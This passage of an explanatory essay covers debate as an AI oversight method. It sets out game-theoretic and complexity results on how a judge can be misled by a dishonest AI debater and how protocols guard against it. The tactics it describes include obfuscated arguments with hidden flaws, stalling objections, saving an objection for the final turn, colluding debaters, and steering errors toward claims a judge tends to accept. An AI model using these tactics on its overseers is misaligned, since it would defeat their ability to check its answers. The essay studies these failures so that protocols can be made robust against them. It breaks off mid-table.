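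A feature debate is a simple case of this game. A world is an infinite list of features, each a number between 0 and 1. The true answer to a question is the value of some function *f* of those features, also between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a program will crash. The debaters give answers *a*₁ and *a*₂, and one is chosen at random to argue first. They then take *N* turns each, and on each turn a debater reveals the true value of one feature that neither has yet revealed. Kovařík and Carey leave out lies because an opponent could point out a lie to the judge, who can check one feature and penalise the liar.

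After all 2*N* arguments, the judge forms an estimate *f̂*, which is the average of *f* over all the worlds that fit what she has seen, weighted by her prior. She updates correctly on each feature but ignores the fact that the debaters chose which ones to show her. Debater 1 receives

|*f̂* − *a*₂| − |*f̂* − *a*₁|,

and debater 2 receives the negative of this. Each therefore wants her estimate to be close to its own answer and far from its opponent's.

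Suppose a program crashes if exactly one of two settings is on, and each setting is independently on 10 per cent of the time. In this case both are on, so the program will not crash and the true answer is 0. Two debaters, High and Low, have one turn each, and High gives the higher answer.

1. Before any arguments, the judge's estimate is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.
2. If she learns that one setting is on, her estimate rises to 0.9, since the other is probably off. If she learns that both are on, it falls to 0.
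3. If High speaks last, the estimate ends at 0.9. When Low has revealed a setting, High says something irrelevant, and when Low has not, High reveals one itself.
4. If Low speaks last, High must not reveal a setting, because Low would then reveal the other. Both say something irrelevant, and the estimate stays at 0.18.

Kovařík and Carey prove that the best answers in any feature debate are those between the two possible final estimates, here 0.18 and 0.9. The true answer, 0, is outside this range, so a best answer can be wrong by as much as 0.9. A debater who answered 0 against an opponent who answered 0.18 would lose by 0.18, whoever spoke last.

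If the debaters answer 0.18 and 0.9, whoever speaks last gains 0.72 from the other. Drawing the order at random makes this fair but doesn't correct the answers. A debater that always spoke last would do best to answer 0.18 or 0.9 at random, because its reward grows with the distance between the two answers. Kovařík and Carey suggest treating it as a warning sign when reversing the order would change the rewards a lot. The debate is then probably far from the truth, because the worst error is at least half the gap between the two final estimates. They add that a real judge may anchor on what she hears first, which would favour the first speaker.

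The example is rare, because both settings are on only 1 per cent of the time. The debate's average error over all four combinations is at most 0.11, compared with 0.30 for a judge who always answers 0.18, so the debate usually helps. But the 10 per cent figure is the judge's prior. If it is wrong and the settings are usually on, the debate will usually mislead her. Kovařík and Carey likewise warn that failures that are rare for a well-informed judge may be normal for a biased one.

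### How many rounds are enough?

With two turns each, either debater could reveal both settings, and the final estimate would be 0 in either order. Kovařík and Carey prove more generally that a debate of *N* rounds has no error if the answer depends on at most *N* features, because either debater can reveal all of them alone.

Adding one more feature can undo this. Suppose there are *N* + 1 switches, each equally likely to be on or off, and the question is whether an odd number of them are on. Neither debater can reveal them all, and the judge's estimate stays at one half until someone reveals the last one. The true answer is either 0 or 1, so the error is one half in every world.

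For other questions, the number of rounds favours one side. Suppose that a program works only if all ten of its components do, that each works with probability one half, and that all ten do work. In an eight-round debate, Pro reveals eight working components while Con talks about something irrelevant. The judge's final estimate that the program works is 0.5², or 0.25, so the error is 0.75. The estimate is the same in either order, so the warning sign is absent. If one component were broken, Con could settle the matter in one turn. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair because one side needs a more complex argument than the other.

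This failure comes partly from the judge's naivety. If she knew that Con had inspected every component and wanted to prove the program broken, she could infer from its failure to name a broken component that they all worked. The judge in Glazer and Rubinstein's model makes this kind of inference. Kovařík and Carey's judge treats Con's irrelevant remarks as if Con had picked its topics at random, so she needs ten rounds when one would be enough.

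Misleading objections can also use up the available rounds. Kovařík and Carey construct questions in which an unlikely problem would make the answer 0 unless an equally unlikely fix is also present. If a dishonest debater reveals the problem, the judge's estimate drops to 0, and the honest debater has to use a turn to reveal the fix. An objection may need several facts, and so several turns, to answer. If the honest case takes three turns and each of four objections takes two turns to answer, the honest debater needs eleven turns and the dishonest one only four. A dishonest debater who speaks last can also save one objection for the final turn, when nobody can answer it. The honest debater can guard against this only by using earlier turns to answer objections that the opponent may never raise.

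As one remedy, they consider a second debate about whether a debater is arguing fairly, but that may be harder to judge than the original question. They expect more from letting debaters make high-level claims that commit them to particular details, which their feature debates do not allow.

Debates converge on the truth more smoothly when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, such as different people's survey responses. Each piece then multiplies the judge's odds by a fixed amount, whatever else she has heard. Suppose she starts at even odds, Pro has six pieces of evidence that each double the odds in its favour, and Con has one that divides them by eight.

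| Rounds | Judge's odds for Pro | Judge's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/8 | 20% |
| 3 | 8/8 | 50% |
| 6 | 64/8 | 89% |

Given all the evidence, the right estimate is 89 per cent. A short debate favours the side with a few strong arguments over the side with many weaker ones, and the error generally depends on how much evidence each side has left when the debate ends. The order in which the debaters speak does not matter, because each presents its strongest evidence. The only equilibrium answer is the judge's final estimate.

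Errors also shrink predictably when some features are known to matter less than others. In another version of the model, each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature, which halves the range in which its value can lie. Suppose each feature can influence the answer half as much as the one before it. More precisely, the answers in any two worlds differ by at most *L* times the sum of the differences between their features, with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Kovařík and Carey's proof shows that after *n*(*n* + 1)/2 rounds, the error is at most

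*L*(*n* + 2)/2ⁿ⁺¹.

If *L* is 1, the bound is 0.31 after 6 rounds, 0.11 after 15 and 0.006 after 55, even though infinitely many features affect the answer.

More rounds do not necessarily mean much more reading for the judge. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures the judge's work by how many places in the transcript the judge has to consult. There is also some experimental evidence that a weak judge gains more from an extra turn. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which concerns training on feedback from an AI judge, compares debates with and without a rebuttal by the first speaker. With the rebuttal, a deliberately weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the standard judge was without it.

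### Stopping after *N* rounds or when nothing relevant is left

Kovařík and Carey distinguish debates that end after *N* rounds from debates that end once the debaters no longer say anything relevant. Their theorems about feature debates all use a fixed *N*. Software can easily enforce a fixed limit, but the debaters then know exactly which argument will go unanswered. Ending a debate when nothing relevant is being said takes a judge. She does not have to reveal in advance which argument will be the last, but she has to recognise relevance, and the stalling objections above are relevant until somebody answers them.

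High's success in the two-setting example depends on a known last move. If Low had one more turn, it would reveal the other setting and the estimate would fall to 0. The dishonest debater's final objection also depends on a known last move. In Glazer and Rubinstein's model, so does the judge's inference that Con would have given a better reply if it had one.

Other results need only a guaranteed minimum number of turns. Once either debater has revealed every relevant feature, nothing said later can change the judge's estimate, so extra turns do no harm. The bound for binary digits also holds if the debate runs longer. If the pieces of evidence are independent, a debater who always presents its strongest remaining piece has done as well as it could whenever the debate stops.

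When the evidence is independent, the judge can also stop early without changing the winner. If the debaters present their strongest evidence first, none of a debater's remaining arguments can be stronger than its latest one. Suppose Pro has answered 1 and Con 0, the odds are 20 to 1 for Pro with two rounds left, and Con's latest argument halved the odds. Each of Con's two remaining arguments can at most halve them again, which would leave them at 5 to 1, so the judge can already declare Pro the winner. A debater that holds back a strong argument risks losing the chance to use it, because the judge may stop first.

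## How do debate protocols with proofs escape these limits?

Kovařík and Carey's feature debates leave out high-level claims that commit a debater to details, but computer scientists have proved theorems about several protocols that use such claims. In these protocols, a claim about a large body of evidence commits a debater to claims about parts of that evidence. The debaters pursue one part at a time until they reach a claim small enough for the judge to check.

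### Narrowing a dispute to one number

Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are from 0 to 15. The right answer is 6, but Pro answers 7. In each round Pro splits the range in half and says how many primes each half contains, and Con picks the half it disputes. This is a small version of an example from Irving and colleagues.

| Range in dispute | Pro's claim | Pro's claims about the halves | Con disputes |
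|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 primes | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 primes | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 primes | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 prime | 14 is not prime, 15 is | 15 |

The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5 and rules for Con. She has tested one number and checked that each pair of counts adds up to the count it replaces. Pro can choose where to hide the extra prime but cannot remove it, because the counts must add up. If Pro had answered 6 and told the truth throughout, Con could not have reached a false claim. Each extra round doubles the range, so 300 rounds are enough for about 2 × 10⁹⁰ numbers.

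Pro can state a false count as easily as a true one, as in cheap talk, but the judge can test whether 15 is prime. Cheap talk was useless because the verdict didn't depend on the truth, and her test makes it depend on the truth. The adding-up rule extends the test's effect back to Pro's opening answer. In the exposure model of signalling, a perfect Con catches every lie (*q* = 1) and an honest Pro never loses (*r* = 0).

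### Why longer debates can settle harder questions

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of the question. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of that length. Irving and colleagues replace the judge with a polynomial-time algorithm *H* and give the debaters unlimited computing power. The range of questions *H* can settle then depends on how many statements the debaters make.

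- With no statements, she can settle only the questions that *H* can answer alone. These form the class P.
- If Pro makes one statement *x*, she can check a proposed solution. This gives the class NP, in which the answer is yes if some *x* makes *H* accept.
- If Con can reply with *y*, Pro wins only if it has an *x* that survives every possible *y*.
- If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the question's length, she can settle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems that need only polynomial memory, however long they take.

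The proof relies on a standard theorem that any PSPACE question can be written as an alternating formula: there is an *x*₀ such that for every *x*₁ there is an *x*₂, and so on, for which *H* accepts. The debate is a game played on this formula. If the formula is true, Pro can keep it true whatever Con replies, until only *H* remains to be evaluated, and if it is false, Con can likewise keep it false. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limit on turns, and simulating a physical process for exponentially many steps.

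Irving and colleagues call this an analogy and do not expect trained systems to solve every PSPACE problem. The judge's work is easy, but the debaters' work may not be. In the prime example, Con must know which half contains the false count, and for numbers of up to 300 binary digits, the best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would need roughly 10⁴⁵ steps.

Complexity theorists have long known that a single powerful prover can convince a polynomial-time checker of any true PSPACE claim. But in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that this result fails when the computation consults a black box, which answers questions without revealing how it works. Human judgement is a black box in this sense. Competition between two provers, as in debate, gets around the problem. A single prover may still be enough in special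 cases. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* reports that Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) need only one when the computation can tolerate a small fraction of wrong answers from the black box.

### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask what debate can do when the honest debater has limited computing power. They assume that Pro answers the question by following known instructions for *T* steps, where *T* is polynomial in the length of the question. Some steps require a human judgement, such as whether a scientific study has a clear flaw, and both debaters can predict these judgements accurately. A debate is "doubly efficient" if the honest debater needs little more computation than the task itself and the judge needs far less than the task.

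In the simplest protocol, Pro describes the state of the work at the halfway point and Con says which half contains a mistake. They repeat this on that half until one step is left, and the judge checks that step. A task of a million steps takes about 20 rounds. With cross-examination, one exchange is enough. Pro writes out the whole record, Con points to a wrong step, and the judge reads only that step and the few entries it depends on. An honest Con can find the mistake by carrying out the instructions itself and comparing results.

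In both protocols, the debater on the correct side always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, so honesty is a dominant strategy. The judge needs at most one human judgement per debate.

Cases where people disagree are harder. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example in which Pro, in a review of whether caffeine helps students learn, excludes a study as flawed.

1. At each step, Pro states a probability, here a 75 per cent chance that a human rater would call the study flawed.
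2. Pro and Con each supply a random number, and the two numbers together determine which way the step goes, with the probability Pro stated. Neither can rig the result if the other's number is random.
3. Con can stop the debate at any step. The judge then asks human raters, and Pro wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75 per cent.
4. If Con never stops it, the answer is whatever the last step produces.

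This version can take all *T* rounds. The debater on the correct side wins at least 60 per cent of the time, and repeating the debate makes the majority verdict more reliable. The work required depends on *K*, which measures how much small errors can add up. If the probabilities of the human judgements all shift by at most δ, the probability of a final "yes" must shift by less than *K*δ.

The number of human judgements grows with *K*² and does not depend on *T*. Even if *K* is 1, the judge needs about 20 million ratings to settle one disputed step with the constants in the published protocol. A computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants. The protocol saves effort only when *K* is well below the square root of *T*, but *K* can be as large as *T* when every step matters.

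The larger limitation is that Pro has to write out an argument that a person could in principle check in full. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI may reach an answer by a short computation even when the version a person could check is far too long to write out. The debaters must then explore that long version without writing it out, by breaking claims into subclaims and following a single path, as in the prime example.

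### Obfuscated arguments

In 2020, *Debate update* by Barnes and Christiano reported on debates of this recursive kind with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. This is called an obfuscated argument. Both debaters may know that it has a flaw, but neither can find it in a reasonable time. Barnes and Christiano had no fix and thought the problem might be an important limitation of debate.

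One of their examples concerns a very large number *x*, the product of two secret primes. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that *x* is not prime, but it does not reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. Pro claims that *x* is prime, divides the numbers between 1 and *x* into ten intervals, and claims that none of them contains a factor. Con knows that at least one interval contains a factor, but not which one. If Con picks an interval at random, and does so again each time Pro divides the chosen interval, its chance of ending on a factor is about 2 in *x*.

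Now suppose that *x* really is prime and an honest Pro makes the same argument. Con again finds no factor, and the judge sees the same kind of transcript. In signalling terms, honest and dishonest debaters pool. The judge rewards obfuscation if she rules for Pro whenever Con fails to find a flaw, but rejects good arguments along with bad ones if she rules against Pro. The probability of exposure *q* is close to zero, so no realistic penalty deters the lie. The PSPACE proof avoids this problem only by assuming that Con can factor *x*.

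### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) makes Pro responsible for finding the mistake. The protocol dates from 2025, but the July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability.

1. Pro answers the question, and Con estimates the probability that the answer is yes.
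2. Pro breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Con estimates how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is.
4. Pro picks one subclaim for the next round and says whether Con's probability for it is too high or too low.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of levels, *d*. A human judgement then settles the last subclaim.

Con's estimates for the subclaims imply a probability for the claim above them. If this probability differs from Con's earlier estimate for that claim, Pro gains and Con loses an amount proportional to the difference, provided that Pro named its direction correctly. At the bottom level, the same rule applies to any difference between Con's estimate and the human judgement.

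In the obfuscated argument about *x*, suppose that just one of the ten intervals contains a factor. Con says that exactly one of Pro's ten claims is false and that each is 90 per cent likely to be true, which is consistent with Con's opening estimate that *x* is not prime. Pro doesn't know where the factor is either, so it will probably pick a true claim, for which Con's estimate is off by only 0.1. If Pro does the same at the next level, Con's error shrinks to 0.01. Pro gains almost nothing because it can't point to a large mistake.

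However, a dishonest Con could give the same estimates when *x* is prime, and an honest Pro would gain just as little. The protocol therefore works only for arguments that do not depend on every subclaim being right. A decomposition is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. The ten intervals have a ρ of 10, because if each answer has a 10 per cent chance of error and no two errors occur together, the conclusion is certain to be wrong.

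Suppose instead that a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Pro says that 66 do. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. If Pro says that only 50 support it, one error is enough, so ρ is 50.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues multiply the stakes by ρ at each level down. Suppose Con starts with a false estimate and tries to return to the truth a little at each level. Stability means that moving the claim's probability by some amount requires an error at least 1/ρ as large in some subclaim. When Pro pursues that subclaim, the higher stakes make up for the smaller error, so Con cannot gain by spreading the error over many levels. An honest Pro that has a stable argument and can answer all its subclaims has an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), whatever Con does.

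The guarantee against a dishonest Pro is weaker. For any strategy Pro uses, some Con of limited size can hold Pro's average payoff to roughly 1/ρ^(*d*+1) times the share of questions Pro answers correctly. Con's strategy depends on Pro's, so the theorem describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits first and the other responds as well as it can. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Con several times in training for each update to Pro. If the subclaims are answerable and stable on nearly all questions, Pro answers all but a small fraction correctly in every approximate equilibrium, though this doesn't guarantee that an honest answer gives Pro a higher payoff on any particular question.

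The theorem has two further practical limits. It shows that a good Con exists but not how to find one, because the construction in the proof needs the true answers at each step. And Con's size is "limited" only if the number of subclaims per level, *q*, is small. The bound contains a factor of 2 to the power 3*q*, which is already about a billion when *q* is 10 and would make the bound useless with 99 papers.

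The stability requirement matters more for usefulness than for safety. If Pro has no stable argument, it may be unable to win with true claims, but Con can still defeat its false ones.

### Picking a subclaim at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* uses the same notion of stability in a simpler protocol with stronger guarantees. Pro breaks its claim into subclaims and says which are true. Con works out how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers, which is called fractional block sensitivity in query complexity. If this sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit ρ, Pro loses immediately. Otherwise, Con picks a subclaim at random and the debate continues on it.

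With 66 of 99 papers on its side, Pro can be wrong about the conclusion only if it is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Con doesn't need to know which claims are false, because picking one of the 66 at random gives it at least a 26 per cent chance of finding a false one. For other kinds of argument, Con may have to pick some subclaims more often than others. It finds the probabilities by solving a linear program, which ensures that any set of errors that could overturn the conclusion has at least a 1/ρ chance of containing the subclaim Con picks.

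If there are *d* levels, the judge catches a false answer in a single run with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*. When ρ is 4 and there are three levels, this lower bound is 1 in 64. A full search with 99 subclaims per claim would cover 970,299 claims at the bottom level. An honest Pro with a stable argument never loses a run, so the judge can repeat the debate and reject Pro's answer after a single loss. In this example, she would catch a false answer at least 99 per cent of the time with 300 runs.

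In the exposure model, a large penalty could replace repetition as a way to deter the lie. With *q* at 1/64 and *r* at zero, a penalty of 63 times the value of winning would be enough, and an honest Pro would never incur it.

Both remedies depend on a reliable judge. Suppose she misjudges 2 per cent of the claims at the bottom, at random. An honest Pro would then lose about 6 of 300 runs, and a lying Pro might lose only 10 or 11. A single loss would no longer prove that Pro lied, and she would need many more runs to tell an honest Pro from a lying one. A Pro that knew which false claims she tends to accept could steer its errors towards them and remove even that difference.

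Honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters in this protocol, and the guarantee covers each individual question that has a stable argument. Neither holds for prover-estimator debate. Con doesn't need to judge any subclaims, only to understand how they support the conclusion, but Pro still has to know the answers.

In the primality debate, Con would object that the ten-interval argument is too sensitive, and Pro would lose. If *x* is prime, however, an honest Pro can make a better argument by running the Miller–Rabin test with 100 random starting values and claiming that *x* passes with most of them. A prime passes every time, while a composite number fails for at least three quarters of the starting values. At least 50 of the 100 results would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion, so ρ is only 2. The rule against sensitive arguments gives Pro a reason to look for a robust one,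 though one may not always exist. A long mathematical proof, for example, can fail because of one bad step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims and keeping debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

The paper also proves that no protocol can do substantially better under its assumptions. If each of the argument's *d* levels has a sensitivity of at least ρ, then Con and the judge together need at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^*d* human judgements to be right with probability 1 − ε. For ρ = 4, three levels and 95 per cent accuracy, that is 58 judgements. The proof treats human judgement as a black box and assumes that each claim at the bottom needs a separate judgement. A better protocol would need to exploit some structure in how people judge, or use the fact that Con can solve the same problems as Pro.

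### Can debaters learn to play this way?

All of these theorems concern debaters who already know, or can predict, how the judge will rule on the final claim. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object that debaters have to learn this in training, and argue that an AI's advantage over people is likely to come more from what it has learned about the world than from an ability to solve intractable problems. A protocol that can certify a right answer may therefore be of little use if the debaters cannot learn to find one.

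In the model, Pro and Con face a sequence of questions. For each one, Pro proposes an answer, the two exchange arguments, and the judge announces whether the transcript supports Pro's answer. The debaters know a set of possible judges but not which one they face. Nobody ever tells them the correct answer. The measure of success is the number of wrong answers Pro proposes.

In one example, Pro repeatedly faces the same question, which has two possible answers, and can use either of two arguments. If Pro uses the decisive argument, the judge announces the right answer whatever Con says. If Pro uses the weak argument, Con's reply decides the verdict. If Con always contests, Pro reaches the right answer after at most 1.5 mistakes on average. If Con always concedes, Pro has a one in four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the weak argument, in which case it never has a reason to change.

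The conceding Con counts as optimal by one standard criterion, minimising losses in the worst case. In that case Pro is right and argues perfectly, so every Con loses every round. Lechner and colleagues propose measuring Con's regret instead, which leaves out the rounds no Con could have won. The total number of wrong answers is then at most the sum of the two debaters' regrets. This usefully corrects the theory, but a Con trained to win would be unlikely to concede rounds it could win.

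More surprisingly, they show that opposed debaters can do badly even by the better criterion. In another example, the debaters know the answers to all but one of the questions in advance, but Pro must guess which argument the judge will accept for each. A loss is therefore weak evidence that the answer was wrong. Debaters who minimise their worst-case regret may give wrong answers in half of all rounds, whereas two who cooperate to learn the truth make at most one mistake.

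Lechner and colleagues conclude that training with cooperating debaters deserves more attention. But their cooperating debaters already share the goal of making as few mistakes as possible. A designer cannot reward debaters for reaching that goal, because the correct answers are never available in this setting, and if she rewards both for a favourable verdict, they may collude. The comparison shows that competition can slow learning, but it does not offer a safe alternative. Pre-trained models also already know a lot about how people judge, so they may face much less uncertainty than in the worst case.

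The results on judging errors are harder to dismiss, because they concern cooperating debaters, who have the best chance of learning. Suppose the best method makes *m* mistakes with a reliable judge. If the judge gets *k* debates wrong, some problems force a number of mistakes proportional to *km*. On any problem, a randomised method makes at most 16*km* mistakes on average. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct label after each guess, *k* wrong labels add only about *k* mistakes. A debate judge who is wrong 1 per cent of the time could therefore train a system that is wrong much more often.

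### What the proofs assume about length

Each proof works backwards from a final claim that the judge can settle, so each needs some limit on how long the argument can continue.

| Protocol | Rounds | Fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Original debate | Polynomial in the question's length | The number of statements |
| Doubly-efficient, by halving | About log₂ *T* | The number of steps, *T* |
| Doubly-efficient, with cross-examination | 1 | A complete record of *T* steps |
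| Doubly-efficient, when people disagree | Up to *T* | *T* and the limit *K* |
| Prover-estimator | One per level | The number of levels, *d*, and the limit ρ |
| Random subclaims | One per level, repeated about ρ^*d* times or more | *d* and ρ |

In the PSPACE argument, the debaters' last statements reduce the formula to a single question for *H*. If another statement can always follow, the debate never reaches such a question, and "Pro has a winning strategy" has no defined meaning until someone adds a rule for who wins an endless debate.

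The halving protocol works even if the judge doesn't know *T*, because Pro can state *T* in its opening claim and is then bound by it. But if Pro claims that a program will run forever without crashing, the run has no halfway point to describe. Con can refute the claim by showing a crash. If the program never crashes, Pro needs a finite proof, because halving can't reach a last step.

When Con picks subclaims at random, the chance of catching a lie falls with every level. If ρ is 4, it is at least 1 in 64 after three levels but may be only about 1 in a million after ten. Without a maximum depth, the guaranteed chance is zero, and no finite number of repetitions can raise it.

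Prover-estimator debate has a similar problem with rewards. Pro's guaranteed payoff for honesty is 1/ρ^(*d*+1) when the largest stake is 1, which also shrinks towards zero as *d* grows. More importantly, every check before the last one compares Con's estimates only with one another. If Con's estimates are false but consistent from one level to the next, Con loses nothing until a human judgement contradicts one of them.

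A debate can also lack an agreed end point because the debaters dispute the final check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a dispute about a large change to a program, which narrows to one function, then to one call to a software library, and finally to which version of the library is installed. The judge can look that up. But if the losing debater may reply that the installation record is wrong, and then that the evidence against the record is unreliable, the version number doesn't settle the debate and the proofs no longer apply.

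## What changes when a conversation has no deadline?

Every protocol with a proof needs a limit on how far an argument can run before it reaches a claim the judge can settle. Economists have a separate theory of cheap talk without any such limit, in which one party knows something and the other must act on it. *Long Cheap Talk* (Aumann and Hart, 2003) shows that a long conversation can achieve more than a single message, even when only one party has anything to tell and could say it all at once.

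### A compromise that one message cannot reach

In an invented example, a program has one of three faults, A, B or C, each equally likely. An AI adviser knows which one it is, but the user does not. She can apply the fix for one fault, rewrite a module, or do nothing. The right fix is worth 10 to her, a wrong fix 0, and doing nothing 5. A rewrite is worth 6 if the fault is A or C, and 0 if it is B, which lies in another module. The adviser has the following payoffs, which favour rewrites.

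| | Fix A | Fix B | Fix C | Rewrite | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fault is A** | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| **Fault is B** | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Fault is C** | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

Without advice, the user does nothing and gets 5. If the adviser names the fault and she believes it, an adviser who knows the fault is A will say "B", which gives the adviser 2 instead of 1. Suppose instead that the adviser says only whether the fault is B. After "not B", A and C are equally likely. Guessing a fix is then worth 5 to the user and a rewrite is worth 6, so she rewrites. An adviser who knows the fault is B will therefore say "not B", which gives the adviser 3 instead of 2.

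A longer conversation solves both problems.

1. The adviser says "B" or "not B". After "B", the user applies fix B.
2. After "not B", they toss a fair coin.
3. If it lands heads, they stop talking and she rewrites the module. If it lands tails, the adviser names A or C and she applies that fix.

An adviser who knows the fault is B gets 2 by saying so. Saying "not B" would give the adviser 3 after heads and 0 after tails, an average of 1.5. If the fault is A, saying "B" gives 2, while saying "not B" gives 4 after heads and 1 after tails, an average of 2.5. After tails, the adviser gets 1 for naming the right fault and 0 for naming the wrong one. The same calculations apply to C, so the adviser never gains by lying.

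The user gets 10 when the fault is B, and 6 or 10 when it is not, for an average of 8.67. No equilibrium with a single message gives her more than 7.33. If some message makes her apply fix B for certain, an adviser who knows the fault is A or C can get 2 by sending it, so he will never send a message that leads for certain to the correct fix. At best, she then gets 10 when the fault is B and 6 when it is not, for an average of 7.33. If no message makes her apply fix B for certain, she gets at most 6.67.

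The coin toss is a compromise between the rewrite the adviser wants and the fix the user wants. Any chance of heads between one third and two thirds keeps the adviser honest, so the coin doesn't have to be fair. The user would prefer one third.

### A coin that neither party can bias

If the adviser tossed the coin in private, it would always report heads, and if the user did, they would always report tails. They can avoid this with a jointly controlled lottery, which *Games with incomplete information* (Forges, 2019) traces to work by Aumann, Maschler and Stearns in 1968. Each party picks 0 or 1 at random, and they reveal their numbers simultaneously. Matching numbers count as heads and different numbers as tails. As long as one party picks each number half the time, the chance of a match is even whatever the other picks. Pro and Con use the same method in doubly-efficient debate when each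 supplies a random number.

The parties must reveal their random numbers simultaneously, because whoever went second could choose the result of the lottery. So in the theory, both parties can speak in every round. The user has no information to give, but without her random number the adviser would control the lottery.

After "not B", the rest of the conversation has at least two equilibria. In one, the adviser babbles and the user rewrites the module. In the other, the adviser names the fault truthfully. The coin only selects between them, and nothing forces the parties to follow it. After heads, which selects babbling, the user would like to hear more, but the adviser has no reason to tell her. After tails, the adviser would like to say nothing, but it cannot gain from silence if she treats silence as "A".

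In an AI protocol, software could toss a public coin instead, but the designer would still need a conversation with two equilibria worth choosing between.

### Steps that change beliefs and steps that change payoffs

The table follows one course of the conversation, in which the fault is A and the coin lands tails.

| Stage | User's belief that the fault is A | Adviser's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
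| Before anyone speaks | 33% | 2.5 |
| After "not B" | 50% | 2.5 |
| After tails | 50% | 1 |
| After "A" | 100% | 1 |

Each step changes only one of the two columns. A message changes the user's belief but not the adviser's payoff, because an adviser who is willing to send either of two messages must expect the same payoff from both. If an adviser would never send a certain message, the theory assigns it a notional payoff after that message to keep the column fixed. The coin changes the adviser's payoff but not the user's belief, because it carries no information about the fault.

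Each column is also a martingale, meaning its current value is the average of its possible next values. Before the coin toss, the adviser expects 2.5, the average of 4 and 1. Mathematicians call a process with both properties a dimartingale. Hart introduced dimartingales in the 1980s to describe the equilibria of infinitely repeated games, and Aumann and Hart then applied them to long conversations.

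Their theorem, as Forges sets it out, covers games with finitely many states and actions. A set of payoffs can result from a long conversation exactly when a dimartingale starts from those payoffs and settles where the parties have nothing more to reveal. In the example, it settles where the user takes whichever action is best given what she then believes. The full version tracks her belief about every state, the adviser's payoff in every state and her own payoff. The theorem replaces a search through strategies of unlimited length with the geometric problem of finding which points can be reached by moves that change either the belief or the payoff, but never both.

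### The four frogs

The fault example needs three steps. In 1986 Aumann and Hart published a geometric example, known as the four frogs, in which no fixed number of steps is enough. In the following version, the conversation can end at only four combinations of belief and payoff.

| Current belief and payoff | Next step | Half the time, talk ends at | Otherwise, it moves to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 1 | Coin | 40%, 0 | 40%, 2 |
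| 40%, 2 | Message | 20%, 2 | 60%, 2 |
| 60%, 2 | Coin | 60%, 3 | 60%, 1 |
| 60%, 1 | Message | 80%, 1 | 40%, 1 |

When half of the remaining conversations end at each step, the average length is two steps, and fewer than one in a thousand last more than ten. Every conversation eventually ends, but their length has no upper limit.

Now suppose both parties know that the tenth step is the last. That step must lead to two end points with the same belief (if it is a coin toss) or the same payoff (if it is a message). No two of the four end points share either, so the tenth step can be neither a coin toss nor a message. The ninth step is then the last, and it is ruled out for the same reason, as is every step before it. Any deadline, however distant, therefore rules out this outcome.

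A diagram like this is not yet a game, because a listener who is indifferent between two actions can choose between them at random, which creates extra end points. But in 1984 Forges constructed a game with the same pattern. In her later version, an employer talks to a job candidate who may prefer more or less varied work. Whatever their tastes, candidates do much better if the conversation has no deadline. Simon (2002) changed the example so that an open-ended conversation is better on average for both parties than any conversation with a deadline.

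A conversation without a deadline can still end. In *Implementation of Communication Equilibria by Correlated Cheap Talk* (Vida and Forges, 2011), both parties say "continue" or "stop" at each stage. If both say "continue", they exchange messages and go on to the next stage. If either says "stop", they act. The rules must also cover the case in which nobody ever stops, so they let the parties choose their actions "at infinity", after hearing the whole endless exchange. Nobody could do that in practice, but in the equilibrium Vida and Forges construct, the talk almost surely ends. Aumann and Hart's theorem allows for everlasting talk, although Forges reports that no known game illustrates it.

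Vida and Forges say a mediator who hears the informed party in private and then recommends an action, sometimes chosen at random, can produce outcomes that no conversation between two parties can match, even one without a deadline. Unlike direct talk, a mediator can keep the informed party's exact words from the listener.

### How much do extra rounds add?

Extra rounds help in the Crawford and Sobel model, where a biased sender reports a number between 0 and 1, as well as in specially built games like the four frogs. When the bias is 0.25 or more, a single message conveys nothing, but Krishna and Morgan showed in 2004 that a second round of messages can make talk informative.

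In one of their equilibria, the sender first says whether the state is in a middle range or outside it. If the sender says "outside", a jointly controlled lottery decides whether the conversation ends there or the sender goes on to say "low" or "high". The two cut points and the lottery's odds must leave a sender at each cut point indifferent between "middle" and "outside". For a bias of 0.25, the solution that is best for the receiver is approximately the following.

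| What the sender reveals | Receiver's action |
|---|---|
| The state is between 0.08 and 0.97 | 0.52 |
| The state is outside that range, and talk stops (56% chance) | 0.31 |
| The state is below 0.08 (after a 44% chance that talk continues) | 0.04 |
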